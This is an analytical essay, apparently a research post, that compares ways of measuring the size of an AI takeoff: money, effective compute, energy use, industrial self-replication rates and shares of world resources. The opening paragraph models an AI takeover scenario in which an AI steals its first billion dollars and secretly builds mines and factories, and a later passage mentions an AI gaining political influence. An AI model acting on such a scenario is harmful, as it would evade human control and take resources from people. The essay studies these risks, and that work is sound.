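People would also be investing. If they put $100 billion into similar factories under their own control and doubled it every 4 years, the AI would take about 40 years to catch up, when each side would have $100 trillion. An AI that had stolen its first billion would have to hide a growing network of mines, power stations and factories for most of that time. This is a strong argument against a quick takeover through ordinary reinvestment, but it depends on the assumed doubling times and on people keeping control of their own AI systems.

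An AI might do very well at trading at first, but its profits depend on how many mistakes other investors make. Once it has enough money to exploit them all, more money doesn't help. Suppose it knows that a company's shares are 2% too cheap, and that every $100 million of purchases raises the price by 1%. It can buy $200 million worth before the price is right, for a profit of about $2 million. An AI with $200 billion can't make more from the same mistake. Other investors may also stop trading with an AI that always wins.

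A generous guess is that the AI doubles its money every month until it has $100 billion, and can then make $100 billion a year from trading. It would get through the first two orders of magnitude in under seven months instead of 16 years. If it kept investing its trading profits in its factories, it would reach $100 trillion after about 19 years in total. Trading halves the time, but the AI would still spend nearly all of those 19 years building things.

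Raising money from investors might work better. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and about $94 billion in November. An AI that started with $1 billion and doubled it every 2.4 years would take more than 17 years to reach the combined total. But investors would expect shares and a say in how the AI used the money.

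## Computing power as the resource counted

Much of the money in an AI takeoff would be spent on computing power, so it makes sense to count computing power directly. This avoids relying on share prices and discount rates, but it creates a new problem because better software can do the work of more chips.

### Chips and their equivalents

Physical compute is the number of chips a system has and how fast they work. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The number of chips is a stock and operations per second are a flow, but AI companies measure a training run by its total number of operations. If 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, they finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

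Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better software. The factor is how many times more hardware the old software would have needed to get the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025, and its next one with 3 × 10^25 operations and better algorithms in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so software has made each operation 3.3 times as productive. Effective compute has grown tenfold, or one order of magnitude, of which hardware supplied 0.48 and software 0.52.

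Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so part of the software gain may depend on having more chips. Suppose the company had tried the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, and the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match them. The gain would then be 2.5-fold, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. This is the right figure for a takeoff in which software improves while the number of chips stays the same. Davidson guesses that real companies measure their progress often enough to keep the difference small, and he wants them to publish the data that would show it.

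The factor also depends on what counts as the same result. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put recent software progress at about 4.5-fold a year overall, but somewhat less than threefold when measured only by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Over ten years, 4.5-fold annual growth comes to 6.5 orders of magnitude, and threefold growth to 4.8. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses two factors instead of one. Better algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger ("effective model size") and as if it had trained on more text ("effective data").

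Only the chips can be bought by the thousand, seized, or counted in a warehouse. The software factor compares two programs, and copying a program leaves the original in place. Suppose two firms have 1,000 chips each, and one has software ten times as efficient. Together they have the equivalent of 11,000 chips running the worse software. If the better software leaks to the other firm, the total rises to 20,000 without any new chips. A government that seized the more efficient firm's warehouse but not its software would get the equivalent of 1,000 chips instead of 10,000.

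Researchers devised effective compute to track AI progress and already use it to estimate how large a takeoff could be. Treating it as a resource that one system holds is an adaptation of the measure.

### Three feedback loops and their limits

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill estimated for Forethought how far effective compute could grow once AI does all the work of improving AI. They distinguish three feedback loops:

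| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | algorithms, data and training methods | about 3 months to train a new model | about 12 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | the design of chips and of the machines that make them | many months to refit factories and make new chips | about 6 | about 65% |
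| Chip production | the number of chips | years to build factories | about 5 on Earth | about 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. The probabilities do not account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The software estimate assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 operations to train. Human learning takes about 10^24, based on a brain doing 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. AI could therefore improve by 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add another 7 for learning more efficiently than a person, with very wide uncertainty. They count only gains in training efficiency, so other kinds of software progress could raise the total.

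For chip technology, they expect about 2 orders of magnitude of improvement from the present kind of chip, and 6 if chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that can erase one bit of information. That limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A chip that does a trillion operations per joule uses enough energy on each operation to erase about 350 million bits. That leaves room for 6 orders of magnitude of improvement if each operation has to erase 350 bits, but only 4 if it has to erase 35,000. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

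The figure for chip production depends on how much energy people could capture on Earth. Capturing everything the Sun emits would add about 9 orders of magnitude to it.

The three gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to about 23 on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, every 3 orders of magnitude would bring an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The software loop's 12 orders alone would then allow four such improvements. But those 12 orders make up more than half of the total on Earth, and 7 of them are largely a guess about learners that nobody has built.

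### How large a software-only explosion could be

The software loop has the shortest delays, so it could run for some time before many new chips arrived. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated this case with the amount of hardware fixed. Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Three quantities then determine what happens:

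- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves than it did in 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, determine whether progress then gets faster or slower. They ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. It ranged from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

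After each doubling of software efficiency, the model gives the time for the next one as

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p is how well extra AI labour translates into faster research, after allowing for duplicated work and a shortage of computing power for experiments. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The model lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

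Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly chosen values. They measured results in years of progress, each equal to one order of magnitude of effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year. They found a 60% chance that software alone would add at least 3 orders of magnitude in one year, and a 20% chance that it would add at least 10. The chances of the same gains within four months were about 40% and 10%. A gain of 30 orders of magnitude in a year would require a ceiling at least that far away or a radically different kind of AI.

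The ceiling is arguably arbitrary. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the starting AI takes 10^28 operations to train, 4 orders of magnitude more than human learning takes. Their range therefore leaves 2 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvement beyond human learning. No theory of the best possible learner supports either number, and they admit to "a fair amount of guesswork".

The formula shows how much the choice matters. The next table gives the growth in software efficiency over the first year, in orders of magnitude, with the median initial speed-up and an illustrative p of 0.3:

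| Distance to the ceiling | r = 1.2 at the start | r = 2.4 at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 14 |

If r is at its median, raising the ceiling by 10 orders of magnitude adds less than one order of magnitude to the first year's growth, because r drops below 1 long before software nears the ceiling. But if r is 2.4, that growth depends almost entirely on the ceiling. The objection is therefore strong against forecasts of 10 orders of magnitude or more, but fairly weak against a forecast of 3 or 4.

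### When self-improvement accelerates, fades or diverges

Models like this one belong to a family that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses in general terms. If A is some measure of an AI's capability, the usual starting point is

dA/dt = kA^q,

so the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. (Ord writes r for the exponent, but it is a different quantity from Davidson and Houlden's r.) With A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year, growth takes this long:

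| Exponent q | Time to grow by 3 orders of magnitude | Time to grow by 6 orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 999 years | about 1 million years |
| 0.5 | 61 years | about 2,000 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years |

Growth is exponential when q is 1. If q is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and if q is above 1, it rises until A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Davidson and Houlden's model starts out in this form, with q = 1 + p(1 − 1/r). If p is 0.3, their range for r gives a q between 0.55 and 1.22, and their median gives 1.05, which is very close to the border between slowing and accelerating growth. Ord warns that our measurements of AI are too noisy to predict what happens near such a border.

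Growth in every row of the table eventually reaches 6 orders of magnitude and would continue to 60. The exponent therefore determines how long growth takes but does not limit its size. The limit has to come from something the equation leaves out.

Ord's main objection to the equation is that it treats improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, an AI can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however quickly the gains grow. A singularity requires the generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite, and the gains to add up without limit. Equal gains in every round would meet the second condition.

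Ord illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff from 1985. Digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, which makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose each doubling takes at least three months because building the new machines takes that long. Speed then doubles five times in the first four years, a 32-fold increase or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and continues to grow by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

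Ord expects a real explosion to have roughly three stages. Growth speeds up as AI takes over the research and generation times fall, settles into a faster exponential once those times can fall no further, and levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. That ceiling could be the best possible reasoning, the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or a weakness in the AI that started the process. Two explosions that began identically could therefore end at very different sizes.

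The size of a takeoff also does not determine its speed. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings, would take ten years at the recent pace of one doubling every three months, but 40 days at the theoretical maximum that Forethought gives, roughly one doubling a day.

Early measurements would not reveal a takeoff's final size. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow about 310-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, but it would not be heading for a singularity. Slow growth now doesn't rule one out either, because a singularity depends on how the whole process behaves.

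When A stands for efficiency, as it does in Davidson and Houlden's model, Ord calls the result of its growth a "labour explosion" because it provides more AI workers of the same kind. This is probably a lower limit, since those workers could also research how to make AI more intelligent. But even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that is good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and abilities that can't be checked this way might stop improving. Effective compute could then become very large while political judgement, for example, improved only modestly.

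### Measuring from outside

Outsiders can't see a company's software and often have to guess how much hardware it used. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing how loss had fallen across the company's models. The loss was measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this loss.

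Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had been far higher. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. In earlier years, growth in raw computing power had probably contributed more. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it, and counting only the operations in final training runs leaves out much of that use.

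Suppose an outsider believes a model took 10^27 operations to train when it took 10^26. The outsider has overestimated the hardware by a factor of ten and, if the model's abilities are visible, underestimated the software by the same factor. The estimate of effective compute is still correct because the two errors cancel. But the mistake matters a lot to a government that wants to limit AI by limiting chips, since a rival with the same software could match the model with a tenth of the hardware the government expected. California and New York both use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their AI laws.

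backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres might already be out of date. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest ones could still have used more. That is a fair reading, and it leaves outsiders unsure about exactly the models they care about most.

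It is also unclear how to measure the software. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Pretraining loss leaves out what reinforcement learning added, so by that measure OpenAI's software barely improved between GPT-4o and o3.

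More recently, the two measures have differed in the other direction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, the capabilities index sped up much less. An analyst could therefore report either a sudden jump in software progress or a much milder change, depending on the measure used.

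Better access to a company's internal data helps only to a limited extent. The evaluator METR studied such data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers catch up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

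Kaplan's disclosure also affects the estimate of how much further software can improve. If an AI that matches top human experts turns out to need only 10^26 training operations, that will be 2 orders of magnitude more than human learning takes, instead of 5. With the same ceiling, 9 orders of magnitude of software progress would remain instead of 12, because programmers would already have made the other 3.

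### Compute in the running example

In the running example, effective compute grows by 6 orders of magnitude, 3 from hardware and 3 from software. If each chip and its cooling use 1 kilowatt, the firm runs 100,000 chips on 100 megawatts on the first day and 100 million chips on 100 gigawatts on the last. An inspector who visited all the firm's warehouses could confirm the growth in hardware but would find no evidence of the growth from software.

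| Source of growth | Running example | Forethought's estimate of the room for growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 3 | about 12 |
| Chip technology | 0 | about 6 |
| Chip production | 3 | about 5 on Earth |
| Total | 6 | about 23 |

The last column is for the whole world, whereas the firm could get some of its chips by outbidding other buyers. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, growth of 6 orders of magnitude would take six years. The firm does it in two, which is three times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's forecast covers only software, which in this case grows by 3 orders of magnitude in two years. The firm falls short of the result they thought 60% likely unless nearly all of that software growth came within a single year.

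The equal split between hardware and software is a matter of bookkeeping, because software research also uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose the firm's research compute grows steadily over two years, along with its other hardware, to 1,000 times the original amount. This growth alone makes software progress 22 times as fast by the end and about 7 times as fast on average. Most of the software gain therefore comes from the added hardware, since with the same labour but no new chips, software efficiency would have grown by only about 0.4 orders of magnitude instead of 3.

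If the software leaked on the last day, the firm's count would still be 6, but a rival with as many chips would be its equal. If a government took the chips instead, the firm would still have its thousandfold better software but no chips to run it on.

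## Energy, materials and machines

Replacing those chips would take factories, metal and electricity, all of which we can measure without knowing their prices. In the running example, the growth of world output depends on which prices we use, but the firm's power use grows a thousandfold regardless, because a watt is the same amount of power on both days.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into GDP. Binder expects prices to collapse once machines make everything, including more machines. Military strength and material comfort would then depend on how much gets built, regardless of its price.

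Adding different goods together brings back the problem with prices. If an economy makes ten times as much electricity but only twice as much steel, its total growth depends on how we weight steel against electricity, and we usually use prices to do that. The problem doesn't arise if we stick to one physical unit, or if everything grows at the same rate.

### The Kardashev scale

The best-known scale of energy use comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by energy consumption while estimating how much power another civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. According to Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, Type I was close to Earth's level at the time, about 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II used the whole output of its star (4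 × 10^26 watts) and Type III that of its galaxy (4 × 10^37 watts). In the popular version, which came later, a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that reaches its planet.

The astronomer Carl Sagan spaced the types ten orders of magnitude apart and allowed fractions, with Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts and Type 1.1 at 10^17. The usual formula for this continuous version is

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

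where P is power in watts. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K.

| | Power in watts | K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running example, first day | 10^8 | 0.20 |
| Running example, last day | 10^11 | 0.50 |
| Humanity around 1800 | 7 × 10^11 | 0.58 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 1.13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.06 |

Human energy use has grown by 1.4 orders of magnitude since 1800, based on the figure for that year in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts current use at about 5 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output, so matching the Sun would require another 13.3 orders of magnitude of growth, or 44 doublings. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) found that actual growth has differed greatly from that, and *2060* (2022) gives an average of 2.43% a year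 between 1965 and 2020. At that rate, human energy use would match the Sun's output in nearly 1,300 years.

Kardashev made the scale for civilisations, so applying it to one firm is an adaptation. The firm's K rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A rise in K is always a tenth of the resource count, so it adds no information about growth beyond the count of 3, but K also shows the firm's absolute level of energy use. On the last day the firm uses nearly twice as much electricity as all the world's data centres did on average in 2025, which Gurses gives as 55 gigawatts. That is still only about half a percent of humanity's energy use.

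The firm's power use can be measured as electricity or as primary energy, meaning fuel and other energy as people first obtain it. Gurses estimates that delivering one unit of electricity in 2025 took 2.3 units of primary energy, so the firm's 100 gigawatts could be recorded as 230. Energy statistics count fossil fuel by the heat in it, but solar power by the electricity it produces. Power stations turn about 38% of the heat in fossil fuel into electricity. If the firm ran on fossil fuel on the first day and on solar panels on the last, its resource count in primary energy would therefore be 2.6 instead of 3.

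*Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) warns against taking the scale's energy values literally and treats it as a crude guide to how easily astronomers could detect a civilisation. The scale is also a coarse measure of a takeoff on Earth, since using all the sunlight that reaches the planet would raise humanity's K by only 0.4.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

Growth in energy use requires more power stations, more machines to build them and, for now, more workers. A 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work using otherwise unchanged technology. The calculation has four steps:

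1. Find out what each industry uses up. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 give this for 398 sectors, such as the dollars' worth of steel in each dollar's worth of cars.
2. Add the buildings and machines that each sector needs for a dollar of yearly output, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace the workers. Physical work needs a $30,000 robot body, and all work needs a share of a data centre.
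4. Assume that people consume nothing extra and all output goes into further growth, and look for the fastest rate at which every sector can grow together.

In symbols, the fastest rate is the largest g for which

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

has a solution. Here x is the list of what each sector produces, Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve this, and the solution also gives the best mix of sectors.

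Suppose an economy has a single sector, in which a $1 million factory makes $1 million worth of factory parts a year, uses up $400,000 worth of them and needs another $100,000 worth for repairs. The remaining $500,000 worth builds half of another factory, so the growth rate g is 0.5 a year and the number of factories doubles in about 17 months.

The full calculation gives these rates for factories that run day and night:

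| Costs included so far | Normal downtime: growth per year (doubling time) | No downtime at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

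These are continuously compounded rates, so 0.59 means output grows by 80% in a year. Since every sector grows at the same pace, total output does too, whatever prices we use to add up the sectors. The mix of output would be unusual, though. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, while robots would make up little more than 1%.

The least certain input is the computing power needed to replace a person. The calculation uses 10^15 operations a second, the middle of a plausible range that spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth falls by about two fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, although Binder writes that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. The choice of country matters less. With free labour and less detailed data, the rate is 0.54 for the United States and ranges from 0.39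 in Germany to 0.68 in France for other rich countries. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are unreliable.

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow like this immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates the transition. If half of all output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3, while machinery output doubles within months. Steel and electricity can't simply be added together, so there is no single date on which the whole economy has doubled, and the post uses energy as the best available stand-in.

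The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes the robots can change how they work. They don't need offices, and machines built to last thirty years make little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods also become attractive. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which suits an economy where robots are cheap. With such changes, the central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Several of the changes rest on rough guesses, so this range deserves less confidence than the earlier figures.

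### Electricity, oil and metals

Readers of the series questioned its treatment of energy and raw materials. The growth rate of 0.79 a year assumes that the economy keeps burning fossil fuels. At the costs projected for 2030, the rate would be 0.50 if the economy switched entirely to nuclear power, and 0.45 if it switched to solar panels with four hours of battery storage. One commenter objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. The series' author agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

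More batteries would slow a solar economy further, but nuclear power would still be available, so growth probably wouldn't fall far below 0.50. Still, the objection suggests that the table is too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, since the table's allowance for more expensive mining and energy only lowers growth to 0.70. Binder puts the doubling time of an all-electric economy at closer to two years than one.

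Oil would run short first. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain, and growing fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. The series concluded that the economy could not grow tenfold under any assumption about oil resources. A commenter objected that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, and the author answered that the conclusion covered only today's production methods. Given that limit, the oil figures are better evidence that production methods would change than that growth would stop.

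Metals are most naturally measured by mass. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Ten times as many buildings and machines of the present kind would need another 7.2 billion tonnes, but the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 or 6 billion tonnes. Copper therefore limits growth to about 0.9 orders of magnitude unless something replaces it. Aluminium can replace it in most electrical equipment, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier, and aluminium ore is plentiful.

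The series estimates that poorer ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year, partly because mining is a small part of the economy. A commenter was more worried about gold and silver, and roughly estimated that extracting today's quantities from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. People would use less gold as its price rose, but electronics need some. This worry seems reasonable, because industry may need a metal even if it accounts for little spending, but it applies to a few special materials and not to iron or aluminium. Another commenter expected chip factories to become the bottleneck after a few doublings.

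### Growth that accelerates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reaches a similar starting speed with two simpler calculations. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines, so it could reproduce them in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to cut that to a year or less. The second calculation considers a $100,000 robot that does the work of six labourers and earns $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, which they lengthen to about a year after allowing for the cost of new factories and the savings from AI labour. The agreement with the input-output estimate is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first calculation.

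They expect a large gain even before robots arrive, as AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Better workers (2×), better-run firms (3×) and office staff moving to manual jobs (2×) might together raise physical output about tenfold. That looks optimistic, because factories would need far more machinery and materials than they now have.

The two estimates differ more in how growth continues afterwards. Growth is steady in the input-output calculation because technology doesn't change. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories gain experience, as solar panels and computers have, so that the doubling time halves after every one to five doublings. They suggest a maximum speed of one doubling every few days or weeks, because rats can double their numbers in six weeks and fruit flies in days. Extending the experience curves until Earth is full of robots is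 probably unreliable, because it gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that energy would limit growth to a slower pace. A solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make its successor's panels, and today's panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. Another commenter replied that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days, so the limit comes from current panels rather than from physics. Both seem right, and the energy limit would matter most at the start, before anyone had invented better panels. Smaller machines could also copy themselves faster. An engineer who commented on the input-output series calculated that a machine shop at one fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster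 at a smaller scale.

### From rates to orders of magnitude

At a steady rate g, growth by M orders of magnitude takes 2.303 × M / g years. The last row of the table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings until it reaches six weeks.

| Growth | One order | Three orders | Ten orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World energy use, 1965–2020 | 96 years | 288 years | 959 years |
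| Input-output, delays and consumption (0.32) | 7.2 years | 22 years | 72 years |
| Input-output, delays only (0.59) | 3.9 years | 12 years | 39 years |
| Input-output, improved methods (1 to 2) | 1.2–2.3 years | 3.5–6.9 years | 12–23 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, accelerating | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |

Starting from today's economy would add a few years to each of the input-output figures. The firm in the running example increases its power use a thousandfold in two years, which is faster than the growth in any row of the table. It can do this because it starts small and buys electricity and equipment from everyone else. Another thousandfold increase would take it to 100 terawatts, which is five times what humanity uses now and more than anyone could sell it.

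Long before ten orders of magnitude, the economy would run into physical limits. The next table shows roughly where, if energy use and the stock of metal grow in step with output:

| Limit | Orders of magnitude above today |
| --- | --- |
| Oil, with present methods | at most 0.6 |
| Copper, without substitutes | 0.9 |
| Everybody lives like a wealthy American | just over 1 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 1°C | 2 |
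| Solar panels cover a quarter of Earth's surface | 2.7 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4 |

The row on living standards is Binder's estimate of how much physical output people could readily use. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Others answered that automated factories can keep doubling whether or not people want what they make, and that an arms race can absorb any amount of output. Consumer demand could probably account for the first order of magnitude of growth. Growth beyond that depends on whoever controls the machines wanting more of them.

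Land becomes scarce when energy use grows by two to three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots using 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 500 times humanity's present energy use. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover at least a quarter of the planet's surface, almost as much as all its land.

Nuclear or fusion power would need less land but would release heat that Earth doesn't otherwise receive. Earth's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates into space. Extra heat equal to 100 times present energy use would therefore warm it by about 1°C, and 1,000 times by about 9°C, not counting melting ice and other knock-on effects. Davidson and Hadshar think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Even the lower figure would be disastrous for people unless most of that energy came from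 sunlight.

Some doubt that raw materials will be a serious obstacle, because shortages have never capped economic growth before. However, a commenter pointed out that the supply of good land limited growth for most of human history. The historical argument therefore covers only about the past two centuries, in which the economy grew far less than a thousandfold.

Growth of ten orders of magnitude would raise humanity's energy use to 1.9 × 10^23 watts, about a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Most of the machines would therefore have to be in space, where their owners might race to claim energy and materials.

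### Growth that watts and tonnes leave out

Energy per logic operation, the basic step of computing, has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, according to Gurses. World energy use grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude between 1965 and 2020, so measuring progress by energy use would have missed nearly all of the advance in computing.

Gurses proposes adding an efficiency index, B, to Kardashev's K. Each tenfold cut in the energy per operation raises B by 0.1, so the sum of K and B shows how many operations a civilisation could perform each second if it used all its power for computing. B would help measure a takeoff driven by better chips. In the running example, computation per watt stays the same, so the sum rises by 0.3, as K does. The sum leaves out the thousandfold gain in software because Gurses counts operations, not what they achieve.

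Physical units also don't measure how useful the resources are. As *Kardashev's Conundrum* points out, a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses it for sophisticated computing. Similarly, measuring materials by mass counts a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of chips, and a robot factory's output could double every year even if it made only artillery shells.

Some of the most important capabilities use very little energy. In Kokotajlo's example, an AI that gains political influence would need one expensive computer system, and the people it had to persuade would use even less power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a head of state has the same K as anyone else, −0.4.

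## The share of the world's resources held by one system

A firm that uses 100 gigawatts dominates a world that uses 150 gigawatts, but hardly matters in one that uses a million. To judge a system's relative strength, we have to compare its resources with everyone else's.

### Totals, shares and odds

If everyone's resources grow a thousandfold, including the system's, the system has a resource count of 3 and can build a thousand times as many machines. But its share of the world's resources stays the same, so it is no better at outbidding or outfighting its rivals. A system can also gain share without growing. If a war destroys half of everyone else's factories and spares the system's, its resource count is 0 but its share goes up.

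In the running example, if we treat revenue as output for illustration, the firm's share of world output rises from 0.0008% to 7.7%. Measured by the value added assumed earlier, its final share is only 1.5%.

Orders of magnitude are a poor measure of growth in a large share because no share can exceed 100%. A system that already has half of the world's resources can increase its share by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, even if it outgrows everyone else a billionfold. Odds avoid this problem because they can rise without limit. If a system has A and everyone else together has B, its share is A/(A + B) and its odds are A/B, or the share divided by the remainder. In orders of magnitude, the growth in the odds equals the growth in the system's resources minus the growth in everyone else's.

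| Change in share | Orders of magnitude, by share | Orders of magnitude, by odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 10% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The firm's odds rise from about 1:120,000 to 1:12, or 4 orders of magnitude. This matches the growth in its own resources because everyone else's output hardly changes. If the firm's revenue kept doubling every 55 days and everyone else's stayed flat, it would match the rest of the world in less than seven months, so an 8% share may be much closer to half than it looks.

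The difference between shares and odds matters for forecasts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by the chips' power. In a deliberately naive illustration, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. One more year would take it to an impossible 112%. If everyone else's computing power triples instead, the odds grow by a third each year, and the share is 51% after five years and 82% after ten.

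A system's share also depends on the resource. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, roughly a hundredth of their share of computing power. They rent most of their chips, so their share of computing power would be far smaller if measured by ownership. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, but its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half of that.

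### Hanson's local explosion

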